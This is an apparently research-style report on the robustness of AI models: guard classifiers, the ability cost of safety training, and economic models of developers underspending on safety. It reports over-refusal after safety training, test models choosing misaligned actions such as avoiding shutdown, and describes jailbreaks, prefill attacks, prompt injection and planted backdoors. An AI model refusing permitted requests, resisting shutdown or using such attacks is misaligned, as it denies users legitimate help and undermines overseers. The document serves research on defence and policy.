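The published guards cover a few kinds of severe harm, mainly weapons. A guard trained to recognise questions about nerve agents won't stop a prompt injection that makes an AI agent forward someone's email. To cover another subject, the developer has to write new rules, generate new training data and accept more false alarms. The rules are harder to write for subjects such as computer security, where the same knowledge helps both attackers and defenders.

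A guard works only if its operator runs it correctly. During the 2025 tests, a software bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the guard had flagged an answer. Constantin (2026) reports a larger lapse in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*: Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

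Attacks tailored to a particular defence have broken many that researchers first reported as strong. Guard classifiers have partly followed this pattern. The 2025 paper reported no universal jailbreak of the prototype, but testers later found four against a system of the same design. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

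Developers can repair a guard without retraining the model. In July 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new technique. A guard therefore needs continued testing and repair, which the 1% compute figure doesn't include.

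A guard offers no protection once a model's weights are published or stolen, because anyone who runs the model on their own computers can leave the guard out. A developer who publishes a model has to build any lasting protection into the weights, and that kind of safety training can make the model somewhat less capable.

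## How much ability does safety training cost?

Developers can now train a language model to refuse harmful requests with little loss of ability, but researchers have measured this mostly on ordinary requests and known jailbreaks. Refusing harmful requests however an attacker disguises them is harder, and few studies have measured how much ability a model loses in learning to do it.

### Early results

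The first experiments suggested that small models lose ability and large ones don't. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their main intervention was a prompt rather than safety training. Before each task, they inserted 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two programming tests, this lowered the smaller models' scores but raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size scored slightly lower with the prompt. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might reduce ability more.

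Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that training InstructGPT lowered its scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text, and people liked the model's answers just as much.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) provided the best early evidence on how the effect of safety training on ability varies with model size. In this training, people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict those choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. On average across seven tests, small models did worse after the training. The models with 13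 billion and 52 billion parameters did better when the tests gave no worked examples, and about as well as before when they did. One suggested reason is that larger models forget less when they learn something new.

Bai and colleagues trained their models to be helpful as well as harmless, which probably explains some of the gain. A model that follows instructions better will score higher on a test that gives only instructions, but training on refusals alone does not have this benefit.

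### Reasoning models

Later results for reasoning models were much worse. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by training Alibaba's Qwen-32B-instruct to reason at length. They then trained it separately on two safety datasets, each with 1,000 harmful requests. DirectRefusal pairs every request with the same kind of short reasoning and a flat refusal, while SafeChain uses long reasoning from a DeepSeek R1 model.

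The reasoning score was the average accuracy on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a broader set of mathematics problems. The harmfulness score was the share of 1,000 new harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
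| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy to below its level before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but left the model almost twice as harmful as the original Qwen model. On eight graphics cards, DirectRefusal training took only 10 minutes and SafeChain training took 15.

The loss from DirectRefusal is far too large to be chance, but the loss from SafeChain is less certain because the differences are smaller. The model answered three fewer competition problems correctly out of 30, 14 fewer science questions out of 198, and 21 fewer of the other mathematics problems out of 500.

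Jiang and others, who created SafeChain, reported that it made models safer and could improve their reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues' results for other models suggest why the two groups' findings differ. Training on SafeChain lowered the science score of a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1 by only 1 point, compared with 7 for s1.1-32B and 8 for LIMO32B. SafeChain's reasoning also came from DeepSeek, so it probably resembled what the first model would have written and took only small changes to learn. Huang and colleagues also used only plainly harmful requests from SafeChain, and a different selection might have had a different effect.

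The DeepSeek model lost little ability but also became only slightly safer, with its share of harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost 8 points on science and became no safer, so losing ability does not reliably make a model safer.

The quality of the reasoning a model learns from may matter as well as its style. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model lost 48% to 57% of its general usefulness after learning safety from the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Losses were generally larger when the teacher model was smaller.

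### Rewriting the safety data

If unfamiliar data causes the loss, a developer can have the model rewrite the data in its own words. Xie and colleagues asked s1.1-7B to rephrase the reasoning and the answer in each safety example separately. They kept the original text whenever the rephrased version ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. Before safety training, the model's average reasoning score was 57.8%, and it responded safely to 48.8% of jailbreak prompts.

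| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Jailbreaks handled safely, original | Jailbreaks handled safely, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 98.8% | 91.2% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 95.6% | 97.2% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 100% | 100% |

Rewriting recovered much of the lost ability for two of the datasets, but the model still scored 9 to 16 points lower than before safety training. With DirectRefusal, the model also became easier to jailbreak, although it still refused 99% of one set of plain harmful prompts. A developer who tested only those prompts would have missed most of the decline in safety.

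The choice of safety test matters in other ways too. After training on R1-ACT, the model responded safely to every jailbreak in the table but gave harmful answers to 40% of the requests in the collection that Huang and colleagues used, whether or not the requests were rewritten.

Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, and that reasoning got worse as they added more unrewritten data. They suggest that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. If so, much of the loss comes from training the model on more unrewritten data than it needs.

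### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model practises on its own answers instead of copying someone else's. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined safety training with practice on mathematics and programming in *SAVeR²*. A computer can check the mathematics and programming answers, but OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the safety ones, which is less reliable. It assessed whether the model recognised a harmful request, avoided harmful content, acted consistently with its own reasoning and offered useful alternatives.

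The method also limits conflicts between the two goals. At each step, let s be the change to the parameters that would most improve safety, and r the change that would most improve reasoning. If the inner product s · r is negative, the safety step would make reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues then replace s with

$$\tilde{s}=s-\frac{s\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

This removes the part of s that points against r. For example, if r is (1, 0) and s is (−3, 4), the new safety step is (0, 4), which no longer harms reasoning. The guarantee is approximate and holds only for small steps and the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

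| Size of model | Average ability, before and after | Jailbreaks handled safely, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9%, 47.4% | 56.0%, 98.0% |
| 7 billion | 65.5%, 64.8% | 53.2%, 98.4% |
| 14 billion | 73.4%, 73.8% | 56.0%, 100% |

The averages hide some losses, such as the 7-billion-parameter model's drop from 39.8% to 33.7% on one programming test. Removing the conflicting part of the safety step helped only modestly. Without the removal, the same model scored 32.5% instead of 33.7% on that test and 90.6% instead of 93.1% on mathematics. Most of the improvement over earlier methods must therefore come from something else, perhaps from practising reasoning and safety together.

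The larger drawback was that the model wrongly refused more requests. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%, but the share of jailbreaks handled safely also fell slightly, to 95.6%. The ability scores in the table seem to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores reported with them are identical to that version's. These prompts are deliberately confusing, so the refusal rate on ordinary traffic would be much lower. But a developer who looked only at test scores would miss the increase in refusals and conclude that this training had almost no downside.

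### Safety material in pretraining

Developers can also start safety training during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents about AI systems that face a high-stakes choice and act well. They then tested the models on questions that offered an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown.

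The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions about topics that the invented documents didn't cover. The benefit lasted through later training. After both models received the same instruction and safety training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

Adding the documents throughout the initial training lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of that training, the score fell to 47%, and after later training the model made misaligned choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% when the documents were added throughout. They did only one run of each kind, so some of these small differences may be due to chance. Filtering discussion of AI out of the training text, without adding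 the documents, changed the average score by about a point.

This experiment measured what a model chooses when nobody is trying to manipulate it, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to a jailbreak.

### Does the loss shrink with size?

The claim that larger models lose less ability from safety training rests on little evidence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites only Askell et al. and Bai et al. for it, and one of them mainly tested a prompt.

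A comparison between the experiments of Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues gives a newer test. Both groups trained an s1.1 model on DirectRefusal for five passes at the same learning rate:

| Test | 7 billion parameters, before and after | 32 billion parameters, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 81.4%, 10.2% | 91.6%, 48.8% |
| Science (GPQA) | 39.9%, 25.8% | 58.6%, 35.4% |

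The larger model kept much more of its mathematical ability. It lost more points on science, but the smaller model had started closer to the score of about 25% that guessing gives. Size may help, but a model with 32 billion parameters can still lose half its mathematical ability when trained on badly chosen safety data.

With a better method, the loss may be too small to shrink much further. Sun and colleagues report changes of between −0.7 and +1.5 points for the three models in their table, with no trend. They also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. *aiXamine*, a 2026 evaluation of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, similarly found that overall scores rose with size up to about 4 billion parameters, and that training method mattered more beyond that.

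Canale instead limited the loss of ability and measured how many training examples the models needed. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters had to reduce their false answers to 10%, or their risky answers about matters such as seeking power to 5%, while losing at most 2 points on MMLU. The smallest model managed this in only one of six runs, because it lost ability as it learned. Over the whole range, a tenfold increase in model size reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of about 11 for false answers and 3 for risky ones.

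Most of that advantage came from the small end of the range. Among the largest models, the number of examples needed may have stopped falling. Larger models also gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they had less to correct. The results fit the early finding that very small models lose more ability to safety training, but they don't show that the loss keeps shrinking as models grow.

### Measuring ability and strong attacks together

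A model that rarely gives harmful responses to ordinary requests can give them far more often under attack. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models and found one that gave harmful responses 0.6% of the time normally and 96.5% of the time when the attacker could write the beginning of its response. The jailbreak scores for the methods above come from fixed collections of prompts, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the model. Those methods therefore don't show that a model can be made robust to such attackers with little loss of ability.

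Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, provide one of the few joint measurements. They trained five reasoning models to treat a disguised request like the plain one. Their method works on the model's activations and minimises

$$\sum_{\ell,t}\left\lVert a_{\ell,t}(\text{disguised})-a^{0}_{\ell,t}(\text{plain})\right\rVert^2$$

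Here a stands for the activations of the model in training, a⁰ for those of the original model, ℓ for the layer and t for the token. The sum covers only the last six or so tokens before the model starts reasoning, and these tokens are the same in both prompts. If the original model refuses the plain request, the trained model should then refuse the disguised version too. To preserve the model's abilities, Shah and colleagues also trained it to keep its activations unchanged on harmless prompts.

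They compared this with training the model to write the same output for both prompts. They tested each defence by using reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against each defended model. Such attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the undefended models. Activation training cut the jailbreak success rate to nearly zero on three of the five models, and MMLU scores stayed within a few points of the original.

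Prompt injection was harder to stop. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the adaptive attacker succeeded 37.0% of the time after activation training and 57.4% after output training. Output training did much better on one set of fixed attacks, which succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 29.6% after activation training. Neither defence worked on Google's Gemma-4-E4B. On Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, output training protected better but sharply lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks, and the settings that preserved accuracy weakened the defence.

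A drop of a few points on MMLU may also understate the loss, because safety training can damage long mathematical reasoning much more than knowledge of facts. Shah and colleagues' results show that some models can resist a strong attacker with a small measured loss of ability, but they don't show that developers can rely on this for every model or attack.

The closest evidence for a trend with model size comes from Howe and colleagues' experiments on Pythia classifiers. Canale reanalysed them to find how much adversarial training was needed to bring the attack success rate on spam classification below 10% while keeping clean accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. The compute needed grew as the number of parameters to the power of 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to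 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

The smaller models' longer training schedule probably exaggerates the advantage of size here too. The result also depends on the attack used in training. When the developer trained against a weaker, random attack, no model of any size got below 10% against the stronger one.

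## When would competing developers spend too little on robustness?

Developers are most likely to spend too little on robustness when successful attacks mainly harm other people, when buyers can't tell a robust model from a fragile one, and when rivals are so close that a small handicap decides who wins. Whether robustness takes more resources as models grow matters less, because competition can stop developers from spending even a small amount on it. Nobody has measured how fast the required resources grow for leading models.

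### Harm to other people

Suppose a defence costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm. If only $2 million of that harm would fall on the developer, through lawsuits or lost customers, a developer that cares only about profit won't buy the defence. Economists call the other $48 million an externality. If $12 million would fall on the developer, it would buy the defence out of self-interest, even though most of the benefit would go to others.

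Most defences can be made stronger or weaker, so the developer also has to decide how much to spend on them. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), companies stop investing in responsible development once the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. The public might gain far more than a dollar if the company spent it on responsible development, but that gain doesn't affect the company's profit.

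Competition adds a further cost, because a developer that spends time or money on safety may lose the market to a rival that doesn't.

### A small handicap can go unpaid

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's enmity, e, is how much it minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

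Suppose there are k teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team also adds δ to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens 1/k of the time. In equilibrium, when no team can gain by changing its own choice, these effects balance:

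$$s=\frac{\mu}{e\,k}\quad\text{(or 1, if this is larger)}$$

When enmity and μ are both 1, the safety level with two teams is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, rising to 80% with five teams.

In this model, μ is the largest possible difference in capability between teams, divided by the handicap from being fully safe. Suppose there are two teams, and full safety sets a team back by 2%. If their capabilities can differ by up to 4%, μ is 2 and both teams choose full safety. If they can differ by at most 1%, μ is 0.5, both choose a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. The safety tax is 2% in both cases, so the teams choose less safety in the second case because they are more closely matched.

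### Performance and safety from the same compute

Jensen and colleagues, whose model of competing developers came up at the start of this report, let each developer divide its computing power between performance and safety. Jensen and colleagues assume that

$$\text{performance}=B\,C_{\text{perf}}^{\,\beta}$$

$$\text{safety odds}=A\,C_{\text{safe}}^{\,\alpha}\times\text{performance}^{-\theta}$$

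Here C_perf and C_safe are the compute used for performance and for safety, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with compute. The exponent θ, which stood for a model's parameters earlier, here describes how much harder safety gets as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the safety odds unless the developer uses more compute for safety. If θ is negative, higher-performing systems are easier to make safe.

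A developer's safety odds are the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, so odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of safety. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so two developers with these odds have an 81% chance of both avoiding one. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster. The main version suits robustness better because attackers can target every deployed model, not just the most successful one.

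A developer's chance of winning, W, is its share of the total performance. If its performance is 3 and its only rival's is 2, it wins 60% of the time. Let Q be the chance that nobody causes a disaster and D the developer's own loss if somebody does. With a prize of 1, the developer's expected payoff is

$$Q\,W-(1-Q)\,D-\text{cost of compute}$$

This formula shows how much of the benefit of safety a developer ignores. If Q rises by one percentage point, the developer gains a hundredth of W + D. For two equal developers with D = 1, W + D is 1.5, but their combined gain is a hundredth of 3, because one of them gets the prize and both avoid the loss. If outsiders would also lose 7 in a disaster, the total rises to 10, and each developer counts only 15% of the benefit of its own safety spending.

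### When more compute makes a developer less safe

Suppose a developer multiplies all its compute by c. The extra safety compute multiplies the safety odds by c^α. Performance rises by a factor of c^β, which multiplies the safety odds by c^(−θβ). Together, the odds change by a factor of

$$c^{\,\alpha-\theta\beta}$$

Safety therefore improves with scale only if α is greater than θ × β. If it isn't, the developer has to increase safety compute faster than performance compute to stay as safe as before.

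For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that quadrupling the compute for either safety or performance doubles its output, other things equal. A developer starts with safety odds of 9 to 1 and uses 10% of its compute for safety. The second column of the table shows what happens if it quadruples both kinds of compute. The last two columns show what it takes to keep the chance of safety at 90% when performance compute quadruples.

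| θ | Chance of safety after quadrupling all compute | Safety compute needed to stay at 90% | Safety's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 2 times as much | 5% |
| 1 | 90% | 4 times as much | 10% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 8 times as much | 18% |

The compute used for safety grows in every row, but its share of total compute falls from 10% to 5% when θ is 0.5. The share rises only if θ × β is greater than α.

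The calculation depends on both outputs following power laws. Jensen and colleagues cite many experiments for performance but few for safety.

### Compute prices and subsidies

The table describes what a developer could do. To find what a developer would choose in a race, Jensen and colleagues computed equilibria for many combinations of settings. Their results are patterns in these computations rather than proved theorems.

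When the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in the example, and more likely if θ is smaller. Above that threshold, cheaper compute increases the danger because performance grows faster than the developers' ability to make it safe.

A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals become practically unable to compete and it can use its subsidised compute for safety. This works only because the prize is fixed. The developer would have a reason to keep improving performance if better performance were valuable in itself. Smaller subsidies can increase the risk of disaster by intensifying the race.

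The effect of a subsidy on safety also depends on who gets it. When θ is high, subsidising the developer that is better at turning compute into performance is safer than subsidising its rival, because a larger lead reduces the pressure to cut back on safety. But at the highest values of θ in one example, giving no subsidy was safer still. Subsidising the developer that would lose more in a disaster can also backfire, because its rival may cut back on safety by more than the more cautious developer can make up for.

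### What is θ for robustness?

The best evidence comes from Canale, who found that the compute for adversarially training Pythia spam classifiers grows as model size to the power of 0.60. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the safety compute needed to keep safety constant grows as performance compute to the power of θβ/α. All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute was proportional to their size. The 0.60 is therefore an estimate of θβ/α, and a value below 1 means that robustness takes a smaller share of compute as models grow.

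Canale gives a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for this exponent. The estimates for three other tasks were 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for matching passwords and 0.49 for word lengths, although the last was too uncertain to classify. If these results held for leading models, robustness would become easier to achieve as models grew.

They may not hold, partly because the smaller models had longer training schedules. For the four smallest sizes, which shared a schedule, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87.

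The exponent may also rise with model size. Canale proves that if a total cost is the sum of several power laws, a fit to small models underestimates how fast it grows for large ones. Suppose defending a small model against one kind of attack costs $100, and defending it against another costs $1. The first cost grows as size to the power of 0.5, and the second as size to the power of 1.2. The second cost is barely noticeable in small models, but it overtakes the first when the model is about 700 times as large, and makes up most of the total beyond that size.

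Defence is also harder when the developer doesn't know what the attack looks like. Canale planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5 models so that a hidden phrase triggered a fixed bad response. When the training to remove the backdoor included the phrase, the compute needed grew roughly in proportion to model size (an exponent of 1.01, with a very wide interval). When the training didn't include the phrase, 4,096 examples failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models.

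Attackers can improve too. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted formulas relating these scores to the share of harmful requests that succeeded within 25 attempts. By their median formula, an attacker that scores 50% succeeds on about 31% of requests against a target with the same score. This falls to about 4% if the target improves to 80%, and returns to about 31% if the attacker then improves to 80% as well. So θ looks negative when the attacker stays the same, but roughly zero when attackers keep up.

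The type of attack also matters, since Ehghaghi and colleagues found that a larger model can take much more effort to attack with one method and hardly any more with another. The attack and defence slopes that Howe and colleagues measured for models of a fixed size are better evidence about α, the return on safety spending, than about θ.

Risk can rise even if the attack success rate stays constant, because a successful attacker may do more damage with a more capable model. If the damage is ten times as great, keeping the expected damage constant means cutting the success rate from, for example, 10% to 1%. None of these experiments accounts for the extra resources needed to do that. Outsiders can't do even the basic calculation for leading models because, as Panfilov and colleagues note, developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for safety training.

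### How much of the problem is the race itself?

Even if developers bore the full harm, they might still spend too little on robustness if they were competing for a large prize. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of not bearing the full harm. In Gan's model, three laboratories choose how much of their compute to put into making AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, but a slower laboratory is less likely to win the prize.

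Racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. Gan calculates how much of this gap closes when the contest or the externality is removed. The result depends on which is removed first, but averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap and the externality for 35%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 44%.

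These numbers illustrate the argument and aren't forecasts. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research, then sets competition strong enough to produce that choice. The model also holds safety effort fixed, so it concerns speed rather than spending on robustness. But it does show why one careful developer may achieve little, because when one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway.

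Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when more firms compete, a fixed pool of resources shifts from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect the result to be harmful on balance. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources can make development safer when the number of firms is below this critical number, but has the opposite effect above it. Policies that restrict compute can therefore fail because of the number of firms, as well as for the technical reasons in Jensen and colleagues' model.

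People in a simple version of such a race behave much as the models would predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This evidence is only suggestive, because an AI company has more at stake and more people involved in the decision.

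*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can make firms deploy too early to gain an advantage, but that they may also wait to learn from a rival's experience.

### Do buyers reward robustness?

If customers refuse to buy unsafe products, as with self-driving cars, safety is part of performance. Jensen and colleagues represent this with a low or negative θ.

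*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The firms lose money when the chatbot makes harmful mistakes, and both they and the provider can pay for more safety training.

Competition makes these firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Under Tsoy's formulas, with five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from unrelated to identical), a firm gains 2.3 times as much from cutting its own accident costs as the industry does, because its rivals lose the difference.

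The provider may still spend too little. It profits from safety only by charging the firms more, and it has to bargain over the price. If both sides have equal bargaining power and the firms pay by subscription, the provider keeps only half the benefit its safety spending creates. This matters for robustness because the provider has to supply much of it, through adversarial training or guard classifiers.

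Tsoy's model covers ordinary accidents but not catastrophic risks. It also assumes that the firms bear the losses from accidents, which is true of some attacks but not others. A company whose AI agent falls for a prompt injection may lose its own data or money, so it has good reason to pay for a more robust model. But when someone jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a weapon, the victims are outsiders, and the attacker may be the paying customer. Buyers therefore give developers a stronger incentive to prevent prompt injection than to prevent dangerous jailbreaks.

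Buyers also need to know which model is more robust, which is hard to judge because a model can withstand every published attack and still fail against a new one. In some industries, a regulator makes this judgement for them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) points out that vaccine makers have to show that a vaccine is safe before they can profit from it, whereas AI developers can usually deploy their systems without this step.

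### When disaster would ruin the developer too

A developer may also hold back because a disaster would destroy its own business. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that don't care about harm to anyone else. Each can advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady rate below that maximum. If the better firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

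Suppose the firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and by 5% a year if both keep pace with safety research and avoid all risk. In the model, both are better off keeping pace if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 5% a year. But a firm that races alone also takes profit from its rival, so a risk above 5% may not stop them from racing. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so the firms may race even though both would prefer not to. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high.

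Self-interest thus protects best against the largest risks. It protects less well against a moderate risk of a public disaster, because firms consider only their own lost profits.

Restraint also depends on what the firms can observe. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop developing but can't restart. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop in time. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If the firms aren't confident enough that their rival is rational, this happens in every equilibrium.

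Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. In their example with two teams and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 75% to 83% if the teams know each other's capabilities. The conclusions differ because their teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other, so knowing that a rival is close behind only encourages a team to take more risk. Seeing that a rival has slowed down helps if a firm can still slow down in return.

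Most attacks on AI models cause far less damage than the disasters considered in these economic models, and wouldn't threaten a developer's survival. A regulator can make the developer or its customers pay for such harm. In Tsoy's model, higher fines for accidents increase spending on safety. But they also reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI, and very strict safety requirements could drive the provider out of the market.

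## Do developers pay for robustness in practice?

Leading developers pay for robustness, and some of their most expensive defences mainly protect outsiders. But spending seems to vary widely. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to do less if rivals do less, and no law yet specifies how robust a general-purpose model has to be. Developers rarely disclose what they spend, so the evidence comes from attack tests, published policies and what companies did when a safeguard became expensive.

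### Prompt injection and misuse

Buyers have more reason to reward protection against prompt injection than against dangerous jailbreaks, so we should expect a developer that cares only about profit to underspend more on preventing jailbreaks.

Developers spend money on preventing prompt injection. AI companies helped sponsor the 2026 public competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design its scenarios. Each participating company then received the attacks used against its own models.

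Even so, attacks succeeded 17 times as often on the most vulnerable model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as on the most robust, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini was several months older, so part of the gap may reflect general progress. Another reason may be that customers often can't see that an attack has happened, so they don't switch to a more robust model, and the developer loses little business even though its customers are harmed.

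Li and colleagues at Huawei report that open-weight models also vary widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. The hardest to attack were OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3. The easiest were ByteDance's Seed-OSS, an early Mistral model and the models DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1. These DeepSeek models were easier to attack than the models they were built from. Three models from the second half of 2025, including one of Huawei's own, did worse than a small Llama model released more than a year earlier.

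Li and colleagues suggest that these gaps reflect how much each developer invests in safety research and how mature its training methods are. That is plausible, since better methods were already available, but a high attack success rate can also come from a lack of skill. Some developers have improved. Attacks succeeded 40.2% less often on a Mistral model from December 2025 than on one from September 2023.

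Developers of open-weight models have less reason to make their models robust. Many of their users pay them nothing, and anyone can retrain a published model to remove its safeguards. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model, still withstands most known jailbreaks, although without extra training it failed against Shah and colleagues' adaptive attackers.

According to Li and colleagues, customers of Gemini 3, Claude, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral can write the beginning of the model's answer. This is useful for controlling the format, but an attacker can use it to start the model on a harmful reply. In tests on open-weight models, such attacks raised the attacker's success rate by between 34.6% and 41.4%. The feature fits the theory well because it is convenient for paying customers, while outsiders bear much of the added risk.

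Alibaba's results aren't what one would expect from a company that puts its customers' security first. Its Qwen3-Next was among the hardest models to jailbreak, yet about half of the prompt injections collected in the 2026 competition worked on its Qwen3 VL 235B. The two models faced different tests, so the results don't show which defense Alibaba puts more effort into.

Anthropic is a clearer exception. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promises to keep its guard classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first ones, whatever other companies do. The policy covers catastrophic risks and includes no similar promise about prompt injection, so Anthropic's firmest public commitment to robustness mostly benefits people who aren't its customers. Anthropic may be acting on principle, or may believe that a weapons disaster involving Claude would ruin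 it. The theory seems to fit everyday misuse and open-weight models better than it fits Anthropic's handling of the worst misuse.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has included a clause about competitors since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions:

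- OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The third condition is probably the weakest, because a dangerous rival model makes it easier to meet. If attackers can already get the same help from a model without safeguards, removing the safeguards from a second model adds little harm.

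Suppose two models are equally capable, misuse would cause $50 million of harm, and a guard costs each developer $10 million. If attackers can switch freely between the models, guarding only one prevents no harm, while guarding both prevents $50 million of harm for $20 million. Even a developer that cared about all the harm would gain nothing by paying for a guard alone, so one developer's low spending isn't necessarily selfish.

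Liability could solve this problem. If each developer had to pay for harm done with its own model, and attackers were equally likely to use either model, each developer would have an expected liability of $25 million and so would have reason to buy the $10 million guard. In reality, attackers can't switch so freely, especially when the guarded model is much more capable than the alternatives.

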